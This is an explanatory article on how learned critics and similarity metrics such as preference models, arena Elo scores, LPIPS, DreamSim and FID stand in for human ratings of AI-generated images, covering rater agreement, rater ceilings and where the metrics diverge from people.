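# Learned critics as stand-ins for human judgement of generated images

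## What does it mean for a score to stand in for a human rater?

A learned critic is a neural network, or a formula built on one, that gives an image a score meant to reflect human judgement. People who build image generators use critics to compare generators, clean training data, choose which of several images a user sees, and train the generator itself. In each case, the builders want to know what human viewers would say, and they use the score as a proxy because it is easier to measure.

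Most of these generators are text-to-image models, which start from a written prompt and a field of random noise. In the diffusion design, the common one since about 2020, a network guided by the prompt removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture remains. The same prompt with new noise produces a different picture, so a prompt like "a fox reading a newspaper" has a practically unlimited supply of outputs, some with mistakes such as a five-legged fox.

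People generate too many images for human raters to judge them all. They create more than 3 billion a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) paid 148 crowdworkers five cents a task. The median task took 18 seconds, and the team collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours. At that pace and price, rating each of OpenAI's weekly images once would take 15 million hours, or about 375,000 people working full time, and cost 150 million dollars. Rating a sample is enough for many purposes, but not inside a training run, where the generator makes new images at every step and needs their ratings before the next step can begin. According to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey of the field, human evaluation is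 unsuitable even for deciding when to stop training.

### How people record a judgement

The easiest question to ask a person is which of two images is better. Usually, two generators each make an image for the same prompt, and the rater picks one or answers "not sure". The result is a preference pair, which consists of the two images, the prompt, and a label for the preferred image. Arenas collect such choices from the public. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images without the models' names, and votes for one or declares a tie. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes arena votes as "the closest proxy to real-world user satisfaction", so the human data is a proxy too.

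Alternatively, a rater sees one image and gives it a number, typically from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). The average over raters is the mean opinion score. Otani and colleagues chose this format because a comparison shows only relative merit. An image can be preferred because it is good or because the other one is terrible, and the images used for comparison become outdated as generators improve. However, people find absolute ratings harder to give, and their answers are noisier. Of the 37 text-to-image papers the team surveyed, 20 included any human evaluation. Ten of those used a choice between images, nine used a ranking and only three used a numerical scale.

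A third approach splits the prompt into yes/no questions. For "a wood carving of an owl", a rater might answer whether there is an owl and whether there is a wood carving. The developer can see from the answers what went wrong, which a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show, but the method depends on good questions. Both answers can be yes for a picture of a live owl next to a carving. Negation also causes trouble. For "a church without a steeple", one automatically written question was whether the church has a steeple, so a correct image gets a "no".

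Both examples come from Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, who collected about 108,000 ratings of images from four generators. They used all three formats, plus one in which raters mark each word of the prompt as matched or not. The formats did not always agree. On one set of prompts, Google's Imagen had the lowest average on the five-point scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last on the yes/no questions. Even after the team removed prompts that raters found hard to judge, each single-image format correctly predicted which of two images people would choose side by side only about 70% of the time. A critic that matches "human judgement" therefore matches the ratings people give in a particular format.

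### What the rater is judging

People judge a generated image on at least four qualities. Visual quality is workmanship, such as sharp edges and the absence of smears or malformed hands. Aesthetic appeal is about colour, composition and whether anyone would want to look at the image. Realism is how easily the image could pass for a photograph. Prompt faithfulness is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. A watercolour can be lovely without being realistic, and a flawless photograph of a dog fails on prompt faithfulness if the prompt asked for a cat.

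Researchers divide the criteria for rating images differently. The rater guidelines in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) define image quality as clarity plus details that agree with the real world, so quality includes some realism. They list aesthetics and text-image consistency separately. Under these guidelines, raters should go by personal preference first and use the criteria only when unsure. Otani and colleagues use two criteria, fidelity (whether the image looks real or AI-generated) and alignment (whether it matches the text).

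The ranking of two generators can depend on whether raters judge alignment or fidelity. In one set of human ratings, an older generator, LAFITE, beat another, GLIDE, on alignment, 3.73 to 2.96, but lost to it on fidelity, 1.77 to 2.56. Which of the two is better overall depends on how much weight each quality gets. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias in generated images, collected separate votes on bias, image quality and prompt match for each of 459 comparisons. DALL·E 3 did worse against FLUX.1-dev on perceived quality than its results on the other two criteria would suggest.

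A single vote for "the better image" lets each voter decide how much each quality matters, including qualities the vote was not meant to measure. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people pick more attractive faces as better generations even when both images are real photographs. In 10,000 simulated tournaments run on those votes, attractiveness affected the winner more than whether the face was real or generated. Irrelevant qualities can also affect answers to narrower questions. Wiles and colleagues show an image of a giraffe standing in a field, exactly as the prompt asked, which one rater marked down for consistency, they suspect because it was in greyscale.

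### From votes to scores

To turn a heap of pairwise votes into a ranking, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a score s, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If A won 64 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 64/36, about 0.58. With dozens of generators, a computer fits all the scores at once and can then predict the result of a match-up that no voter saw. Preference models learn from preference pairs in the same way, with single images as the items.

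Leaderboards usually print the scores in Elo units, borrowed from chess. The curve is the same and only the scale differs:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

One unit of s is about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, counting a tie as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

Arena, the public voting site also known as LMArena, uses the Bradley–Terry model for its rankings, as its *FAQ* explains. It multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 so that the scores fall in the range of chess ratings. If the scores are read as standard Elo ratings, the gaps at the top range from large to trivial. On the overall text-to-image board that Arena (2026) published on 3 June, based on 5.4 million votes, the leader scored 1384 and the runner-up 1280, which implies that the leader would win about 64.5% of votes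 against the runner-up. On the art board of 29 November (Arena, 2026), GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led by 4 points, which implies a nearly even win rate of 50.6%.

Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 500 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged. Scores from different pools of voters and opponents are therefore not comparable. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scores 1422 on that art board, but 1195 at its maximum setting on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The rating model also gives each generator only one score. If a generator wins on portraits and loses on posters, its score blends the two in proportions that depend on what voters happened to request.

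### Measuring agreement with people

When a critic scores images that people have also rated, different measures of how well the scores and ratings agree can lead to opposite conclusions about the same critic. In an invented example with four images, A and B are attempts at "a red bicycle", and C and D are attempts at "a crowded harbour at night".

| Image | Prompt | Mean human rating | Critic X | Critic Y |
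|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bicycle | 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| B | bicycle | 4.4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| C | harbour | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | harbour | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the critic picks the image people picked. Random guessing would score about 50%. Both images in a preference pair are for the same prompt, so the pairs here are A against B and C against D. Critic X gets both right and scores 100%, while Critic Y gets both wrong and scores 0%.

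Rank correlation measures how closely the critic's ordering of all the images, regardless of prompt, matches people's ordering. The common version, Spearman's, runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). With n images and no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Critic X ranks each of the four images two places away from its human rank, so S is 16 and the correlation is −0.6. Critic Y ranks each image one place away, so S is 4 and the correlation is 0.6. Kendall's version, which is based on how many pairs of images the critic and people put in the same order and how many in the opposite order, gives −0.33 for X and 0.33 for Y.

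AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires a yes/no label. If images rated above 3 count as acceptable, A and B are acceptable and C and D are not. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly drawn acceptable image scores higher than a randomly drawn unacceptable one. Critic X gets 0, the worst possible value, and Critic Y gets 1, the best.

Critic X's scores aren't comparable across prompts, since every harbour image scores high. Critic Y separates good images from bad ones but misses small differences. Real critics have milder forms of both problems. Wiles and colleagues tested PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP (a network that learned to match images with captions), and DSG, which has a model answer yes/no questions about the prompt. On their prompts from existing datasets, DSG's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with five-point human ratings, compared with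 0.27 for PyramidCLIP. But PyramidCLIP was better at predicting which of two images raters chose, with 64.3% accuracy compared with 49.6% for DSG. DSG marks each question 0 or 1, so it can miss subtle differences.

A low correlation may also mean that the critic's scores and the human ratings measure different things. *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025) found a Spearman correlation of 0.03 between BLIP-2 text-image similarity scores and people's ratings of how far 400 images helped to express feelings of distress. The similarity score may have been a decent measure of prompt faithfulness, but people were rating how much the images helped with expression.

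### Four uses, in order of pressure

Ranking generators is the least demanding use of a critic. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language judge (a general model that reads images and text) choose between the outputs of two generators, checks that the choice stays the same when the order of the images is swapped, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes. A mistake on any one image hardly matters, because the ranking averages over many images. Mistakes that tend to favour one generator do matter, and if the ranking uses average scores, those scores must also be on a common scale.

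Wiles and colleagues illustrate the scale problem with an example in which generator A is far better than B on one prompt and slightly worse on two others. A critic scores A at 0.1 on all three prompts, and B at 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. The critic picks the better generator on every prompt, but its scores don't reflect the size of the differences, so B has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.1. They found a similar problem in practice, where CLIP reversed two of the five differences between generators that their human ratings had established.

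Filtering data is more demanding, because a developer keeps or discards each image according to whether its own score is above some cut-off. Filtering with Critic X would discard both good bicycles and keep both bad harbours. Next comes choosing among samples, often by best-of-N selection, which means generating N images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Critic X would work well for this, but Critic Y would select the worse image both times. Training a generator is the most demanding use. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise the critic's score, perhaps thousands of times, and the images drift away from any that people used to check the critic.

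A critic that agrees with people on average can work for the first of these uses and fail in the later ones, because an average does not show where the errors are. For example, a critic might order 99 of 100 images for one prompt exactly as people would, but give its highest score to the remaining image, which is the worst. It gets 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs right, an accuracy of 98%, and its Spearman correlation is 0.94. This critic is excellent for ranking generators. As a filter that keeps the top half, it lets through one bad image in 50. In best-of-100 selection it returns the worst image, and a generator trained on its score is rewarded for reproducing that image's flaw.

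LAFITE may be an early case of a model optimised for the score used to judge it. Its training included a loss computed with CLIP, and Otani and colleagues found that it scored 0.82 on CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of prompt match, while real photographs with their own captions scored 0.76. Human raters gave the photographs 4.78 for alignment and LAFITE 3.73. Stable Diffusion, which was trained without a CLIP loss, also scored slightly higher than the photographs, at 0.78, so CLIPScore had problems even when a model was not optimised for it.

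Training on a score can still produce images that people prefer, but only human raters can confirm this. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) further trained the open generator Ideogram-4 on reward scores, then entered it in Arena's blind voting. The resulting model scored 1223.5, 19.5 points above the best previous open model, so it would be expected to win about 53% of votes between the two.

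## How far do human raters agree with one another?

When two people disagree about which of two images is better, no critic can agree with both. The rater ceiling is the highest agreement with raters that any critic could reach, given how much the raters disagree. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without this ceiling, because 70% may be mediocre on one set of ratings and close to the ceiling on another.

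### The rater ceiling

Suppose that two independent raters pick the same image on 70% of preference pairs, and that every rater matches the majority view with the same probability a on every pair. Two raters agree when both match the majority or when neither does, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.7

The solution above one half is a = (1 + √0.4) / 2, or about 0.82. A critic that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore agree with a single rater about 82% of the time. It would look better than a second human rater, who agrees with the first only 70% of the time because the second also sometimes departs from the majority.

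The 82% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If instead everyone agrees on 40% of the pairs and splits evenly on the other 60%, two raters still agree on 70% of pairs overall (the 40%, plus half of the 60%). But the best possible critic now also gets only 70%, because it can only guess on the even splits. An agreement rate of 70% therefore implies a ceiling somewhere between 70% and 82%. Collecting more votes per pair raises the ceiling. If the label is the majority vote of three raters, each with a = 0.82, a perfect critic would match it about 91% of the time.

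### Agreement on pairs

For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional data company, trained them with written criteria and had inspectors check every annotation. On 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts, two annotators picked the same image only 65.3% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of pairs. A researcher agreed with a single annotator on 65.3% of pairs and with the annotators' majority choice on 73.4%, as one would expect if voting cancels out some individual errors. But a single annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched another annotator, when the same reasoning would lead one to expect the reverse. All of these rates are rough because the pairs came from only 40 prompts.

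Annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs. Taken at face value, this puts the ceiling on a model's agreement with a single annotator between 65% and 78%. ImageReward, a preference model trained on such annotations, also agreed with a single annotator on 65.3% of pairs, which matches the human rate but may be well short of the ceiling.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could guess someone else's choice. Users of the team's web app typed their own prompts and chose between two images or declared a tie. Friends and colleagues of the team then guessed the users' answers for pairs from the 500-pair test set. They earned one point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only they or only the user had declared a tie. Under this rule, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore, a preference model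 trained on the app's data.

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's performance superhuman. Its lead amounts to about 12 pairs out of 500, and a critic that has learned the average taste of thousands of users ought to beat a single outsider, for the reason given above. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because, as the team points out, they didn't know what the user had in mind. Someone who types "a fox reading a newspaper" may be picturing a children's book illustration and choose the image closest to it, while an outsider who knows only the prompt picks the sharper photograph.

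### How wording and screening change agreement

For rating scales, researchers usually report Krippendorff's alpha instead of a percentage. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement among people who rated the same image and E is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Otani and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that none of the 20 papers with a human evaluation reported agreement between raters, and only four disclosed how many people had rated each image. The team then tested how the design of the task affected agreement, using 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion. When the questions used ordinary five-point labels, agreement (alpha) was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment. When the team asked specifically whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described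 each level of alignment more exactly, alpha rose to 0.39 for fidelity and 0.26 for alignment.

Screening the crowdworkers mattered as much. All the groups below answered the more specific questions.

| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Mean fidelity score for Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a long approval record | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 |
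| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 |
| The same, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 |
| Adults with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 |

The least screened group worked fastest and rated Stable Diffusion's images more than a point higher than the Masters did. Careless rating therefore shifted the average as well as adding scatter. A larger sample would average out the scatter but not the shift, so a critic trained on such ratings would learn the wrong target.

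Otani and colleagues chose the specific wording, only Masters as raters, and three raters per image. Even with this setup, agreement measured by alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on everyday photo captions, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings. With fewer than about 100 prompts, the ranking of the four generators could change by chance, and with few raters per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes beat real photographs on alignment. The team suggests a rough rule of trusting only gaps of more than half a point.

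### Same images, different winner

Raters can agree well with one another and still produce contradictory rankings. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, alpha for the three single-image formats was above 0.5 in all but one case, and it was highest when raters marked individual words or answered yes/no questions. Side-by-side choices were less consistent, with alpha below 0.5 for six of twelve comparisons between generators. This is somewhat surprising, since people generally find comparisons easier than ratings. It may be because two good generators often both follow the prompt, so raters have little basis for choosing between their images.

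The team used two sets of 1,000 prompts, one drawn from existing datasets and one written to test particular skills, such as counting or rendering text. On the first set, Imagen ranked below Stable Diffusion 1.5 on word marks, as it did on the five-point ratings mentioned earlier, but above it in side-by-side choices, as it did on the yes/no answers. Against Muse, another Google model, Imagen did worse on word marks and better in side-by-side choices, and the other two formats showed no significant difference.

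Changing only the prompts had a similar effect. On the skill prompts, all four formats put Imagen ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and behind Muse. The five-point scale therefore ranked Imagen above Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these prompts but below it on the other set. The team counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test at p < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The formats seem to measure somewhat different things, even though all are meant to measure whether the image matches the prompt.

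Some of the conflicts came from prompts that are hard to judge. A rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru can't say whether an image shows one, and judging "a futuristic sculpture" depends a lot on taste. Wiles and colleagues therefore built a "reliable" subset of prompts on which raters disagreed less, keeping 725 of the skill prompts and 531 of the others. On this subset, the four formats gave the same ranking for the skill prompts, but still not for the others. Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test set for critics, also filters its pairs. Filtering raises the highest accuracy a critic can reach, but it also removes the vague and unusual requests that real users make, so a critic's accuracy on a filtered set is probably higher than it would be in use.

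### Noise or taste?

Suppose 100 people split evenly over two images. They may have found the images equally good and answered more or less at random, in which case many would switch if asked again. Or half may like muted colours and the other half bright ones, in which case all would repeat their answers. The agreement statistics are the same in both cases. A critic that gives each image a single score would match 50% of the answers either way, but if the split comes from taste, a critic that knew each person's taste could predict every answer.

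*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected slider ratings of some 5,000 recent generated images from about 200 people, with about 15 people rating each image. The team then predicted which of two images a given person had rated higher. In many pairs, the two ratings were only a tiny distance apart on the slider. As the team dropped pairs with close ratings, the predictor's accuracy rose from 66% to nearly 80%. Dropping close pairs makes the test easier for any critic, but a rise this large suggests that a lot of the apparent disagreement is noise.

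Some of the disagreement reflected taste. The predictor also uses information about the person, such as age and past ratings. On pairs where people had opposite preferences, a single shared score can be right only about half the time. The predictor was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data, and 55.2% of the time for new people after seeing 15 of their ratings.

### Predicting one person's choices

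Simulated users are evidently much easier to predict than real people. In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created 80,000 simulated users, each with a five-part profile of likes and dislikes in things like art style, colour and level of detail. Their model writes a description of a user's taste from images the user liked and disliked, then scores new images against it. It picked the right image for 92% to 97% of simulated users, while general preference models were close to chance. On choices by 894 real Pick-a-Pic users, it got 65.7% right. PickScore, which uses no information about the individual, got 67.9%, though it had the advantage of being trained on Pick-a-Pic.

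Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, got better results on the same dataset by using longer user histories. Their critic scores every image on 50 shared visual dimensions, then combines those scores into a weighted sum for each user. Each user's weights come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that user's past choices. For 631 users, personal weights predicted about 77% of held-out choices, compared with about 70% for a single shared set. The gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on how much history the users had.

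This may overstate how much the critic learned about taste. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the winning image stays on the screen and meets a new rival, so a user's past choices and held-out choices can involve the same prompt or even the same image. Pick-a-Pic may also be poorly suited to studying individual taste. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) argue in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* that it contains little variation between users because it was designed to capture general preferences. They had people rank four images that interpreted the same short prompt in different ways, after discarding sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. PickScore was right about 52% of the time on these rankings. This is evidence that tastes differ when the images vary enough, but because the images were selected to divide opinion, the result doesn't show how often tastes differ in ordinary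 use.

The gain is smaller for people who were not in the critic's training data. Maerten and colleagues reached 66.3% with their personal predictor, against 64.3% for HPSv3, a general preference model. They also adjusted prompts to suit the predicted tastes of six participants and had people compare the resulting images. Images tuned to the viewer's own taste scored 1065 Elo, and images tuned to someone else's scored 1038. That gap implies that images tuned to the viewer's own taste would win about 54% of comparisons, so the viewers' tastes were mostly shared.

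### Whose judgement?

Published ratings come from different groups. ImageReward's annotators were paid and followed written rules for trading one quality off against another. The team also took its test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, which makes the labels more consistent but biases them towards the researchers' view. Pick-a-Pic's users were volunteers recruited on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and visitors to public arenas are also self-selected. Both groups care about the result and know what they meant by the prompt, but nobody selected them to represent the public.

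A large preference dataset can come from a small group of people. HPD v2, which is widely used, contains 798,000 choices from just 57 annotators, according to a comparison of datasets by Maerten and colleagues. The habits of a few dozen people can therefore be mistaken for human preference in general. When the team tuned images to the predicted tastes of different age groups, the images for younger people came out more saturated. They suspect that general critics reward saturated colours because of who rated the training images. The evidence is indirect because it relies on their predictor rather than a count of votes by age.

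A critic that "matches human judgement" usually picks the image that most of some group picked, since it can't agree with everyone when raters disagree. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies the group, the question they answered, the prompts and the highest accuracy that their disagreement allows. An accuracy of 65% is the best possible if raters agree on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, but it is poor if they nearly always agree. For a product that serves one user at a time, the better target may be that user's own choices, with the group's average preferences as a starting point. A critic could also predict how the votes divide. If 60 out of 100 people prefer image A, a predicted chance of 60% describes their preferences better than simply choosing A. The Bradley–Terry model produces such probabilities, but pairwise accuracy measures only whether the critic favours the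 image most raters preferred, so a prediction of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

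## Do measures of similarity to real images match what people see?

Many critics measure how close a generated image, or a collection of them, is to real images, rather than how much people like it. These critics are cheap because they need few or no human ratings, but an image can be close to real ones by some measure and still look wrong to people.

### Distance between two images

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. The result often conflicts with what people see. If a photograph of a brick wall shifts sideways by half a brick, many pixels change, but a viewer sees the same wall. Viewers notice blurring at once, even though it changes each pixel only slightly.

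Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared the internal features of a neural network instead of pixels. Their perceptual distance, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), works as follows:

1. Run both images through a network that learned some other task, usually classifying photographs. At each of several layers, the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at every position. Each number, or channel, measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, is present there.
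2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so that only the mix of patterns counts and not their overall strength.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each difference by a learned weight for its channel.
4. Square the results, add them up over the channels and average over the positions.
5. Add up the totals for all the layers.

In symbols, with layers l, positions p (N_l of them in layer l), channels c, weights w, and scaled features a and b for the two images:

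d = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p Σ_c [w_lc (a_lpc − b_lpc)]²

For one layer with one position and two channels, if the features are (3, 4) for one image and (6, 8) for the other, both scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is 0. If the second image has (4, 3) instead, its features scale to (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Halving the second weight reduces it to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

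The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues showed crowdworkers a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. People had to pick one, a design psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice. The team collected 484,000 answers, which took about three seconds each. The distortions included blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and the artefacts of 96 purpose-built neural networks. Some of the test patches came from real software for enlarging, colouring or deblurring images.

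To fit the weights, the team trained a small extra network that turns the two distances into the predicted chance that a person picks the first version. Training adjusts the weights, which cannot be negative, to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. The original network stays fixed, so there are few weights to learn. The version built on VGG, a widely used image classifier, has only 1,472.

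On the test patches, LPIPS built on AlexNet, an older classifier, matched 69.8% of people's answers. Pixel distance matched 63.2%, and SSIM, a classic formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, matched 63.1%. AlexNet's features matched 68.9% even when they were all weighted equally, so most of the improvement came from the features rather than the human data. Features from a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images did nearly as well, at 68.1%. A network with random weights reached only 64.3%, so the network has to learn something about images, but the exact task seems to matter little.

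Training all of AlexNet on human answers, rather than only the channel weights, raised its agreement with people from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion it had trained on. On the output of real software, agreement fell from 65.3% to 64.3%.

The published figure for human agreement on these patches, 73.9%, is somewhat high. For each item, the team took the five votes and calculated how often a person voting in the same proportions would match them. A four-to-one split gives 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. This method in effect counts each vote as matching itself, so five coin flips would score 60% on average instead of 50%. Without the self-matches, two different people agreed about 67% of the time. LPIPS therefore predicted a person's answer slightly better than another person's answer did, but it was below the rater ceiling.

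### From patches to whole pictures

A small patch leaves out much of what people notice in a picture, such as the pose of an animal or the layout of a room. *DreamSim* (2023) collected human judgements of these larger differences. Stable Diffusion made three images of the same category, such as a particular flower, and crowdworkers chose which of two images was more similar to the third. Over ten rounds of voting, the researchers cut 100,000 such triplets to 20,019 by discarding those on which people disagreed. The remaining triplets had an average of seven unanimous votes each.

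The resulting perceptual distance, also called DreamSim, is computed from the combined features of three large vision networks: CLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and DINO, which was trained on unlabelled images. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. Training adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters and applied a penalty whenever the image people had chosen was not at least 0.05 closer to the reference image than the other was.

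| Measure | Agreement on Zhang and colleagues' patches | Agreement on DreamSim's triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DINO, without tuning | not tested | 90.1% |
| DreamSim | not tested in this form | 96.2% |

LPIPS agreed with people 70% of the time on the patches and 71% on DreamSim's triplets, but the triplet result is much worse. People often disagreed with each other about the patches, so 70% was about as good as a second rater. Every triplet in DreamSim's test had a unanimous answer, so a perfect critic would score 100%.

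DreamSim's 96.2% agreement with human judgements also applies only to clear cases. In the second round of voting, only about 80% of the valid votes matched the first vote, and by the end four in five triplets had been dropped. Its agreement with one person on an ordinary triplet must be well below 96%.

Agreement also depends on which sense of "similar" people have in mind. Zhang and colleagues give the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which has no right answer. Tuning DreamSim on the triplets raised its agreement with people on the small patches to about the level of LPIPS, even though it had never trained on those patches. But the same tuning lowered its agreement on THINGS, a dataset in which people judge how alike different kinds of objects are. DreamSim mostly measures similarity of appearance. Mirroring the reference image changed its choices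 little, while removing colour or shading changed them more.

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* tested LPIPS on much stranger images.

In that 2021 paper, researchers constructed images that a given network represents almost exactly as it represents a target image, though the two may look nothing alike. They then asked people to match each constructed image to one of two options, and had LPIPS do the same. LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, but its match rates were different. For one VGG network, people matched 39% of the constructed images to their targets and LPIPS matched 4%. For an Inception network, people matched 82% and LPIPS matched 54%, though the LPIPS figure varied by about 19 points depending on which network LPIPS was built on. LPIPS may therefore be a decent guide to which of two images is closer to a target, but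 it is risky to use a fixed LPIPS cut-off to decide whether images look the same.

LPIPS and DreamSim need a reference image, which suits compression and restoration, where an original exists. A prompt like "a fox reading a newspaper" has no original, and an excellent picture of it could be far from any particular photograph of a fox. A short distance also doesn't indicate quality if the reference is bad. If the reference shows a fox with five legs, an exact copy has the same flaw and a distance of zero.

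### Distance between two collections

Without an original for each image, a developer can still compare a generator's whole output with a collection of real photographs. The Fréchet distance does this with summary statistics. A network turns every image into a list of features. For each collection, the developer calculates the mean of the features (μ) and their covariance (Σ), which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The distance between the real collection r and the generated collection g, as given in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026), is

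FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The best-known version, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), dates from 2017 and takes its features from Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Lower is better.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

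FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the feature is brightness, on a scale where real photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator whose images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.5² + 0² = 0.25. Its images are as varied in brightness as real ones but a little too bright on average. A generator whose images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 also scores 0² + 0.5² = 0.25. It rarely makes a very dark or very bright image, but someone looking at its images one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

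An FID of zero doesn't guarantee that generated images match real ones either. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient approximation to a Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. The formula is exact if both sets of features follow bell curves. If half of the real photographs had brightness −1 and the other half +1, their mean would be 0 and their standard deviation 1. A generator whose images' brightness followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would score zero, even though many of its images would have a brightness near 0, unlike any real photograph.

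An FID score describes a whole collection of generated images, often tens of thousands of them. A single image has no spread to measure, so nobody can use FID to choose the best of ten images for a prompt or to decide which images to filter out.

### How FID compares with human judgement

*HYPE* (2019) was an early benchmark that made a comparison with people. Paid evaluators saw real and generated images one at a time and labelled each as real or fake. The score is the share of images they got wrong, so a higher score means a more realistic generator. All the generators were GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older design in which the generator is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones.

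The team tested StyleGAN, a face generator, with and without a setting that pulls every face part of the way towards the average face, which makes the faces more typical and less varied. Evaluators were wrong on 27.6% of images with the setting and 19.0% without it. But FID was 13.8 with the setting and 4.4 without it, so the more convincing faces had the worse score. As in the brightness example, the evaluators judged single images, while FID also penalises a lack of variety.

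Across six face generators, the Spearman correlation between human error rate and FID was −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This result depends heavily on one generator, though it is widely cited as evidence against FID.

A StyleGAN trained on small celebrity photographs had both the highest error rate, 50.7%, and the worst FID, 131.7. Across the other five generators, the correlation is −0.8. The six generators were also trained on two face datasets, and FIDs measured against different photographs aren't really comparable. On five categories of objects and animals, the correlation was in the right direction but weak, at −0.28.

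Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) provided stronger evidence in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, which tested 41 generators on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether an image was real or fake. They made the most errors on images from diffusion models on three of the datasets, and diffusion models tied with GANs on the fourth, a set of faces. Yet FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. No common measure based on Inception's features correlated strongly with people's answers, except on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny images.

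Diversity doesn't seem to explain the conflict here, although it did for StyleGAN's two settings. Stein and colleagues used a separate measure of diversity within each category and found that GigaGAN, for example, was further from the real photographs in diversity than most diffusion models were, but had a better FID. They also checked whether participants had mistaken unusual real photographs for fakes, and found no sign of it.

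The Inception network is the more likely cause. Stein and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the Fréchet distance. In portraits, these regions were usually outside the face, and in bedrooms they covered a single object. This makes sense because Inception was trained to name the main object in a photograph, and a distorted smile rarely changes the label.

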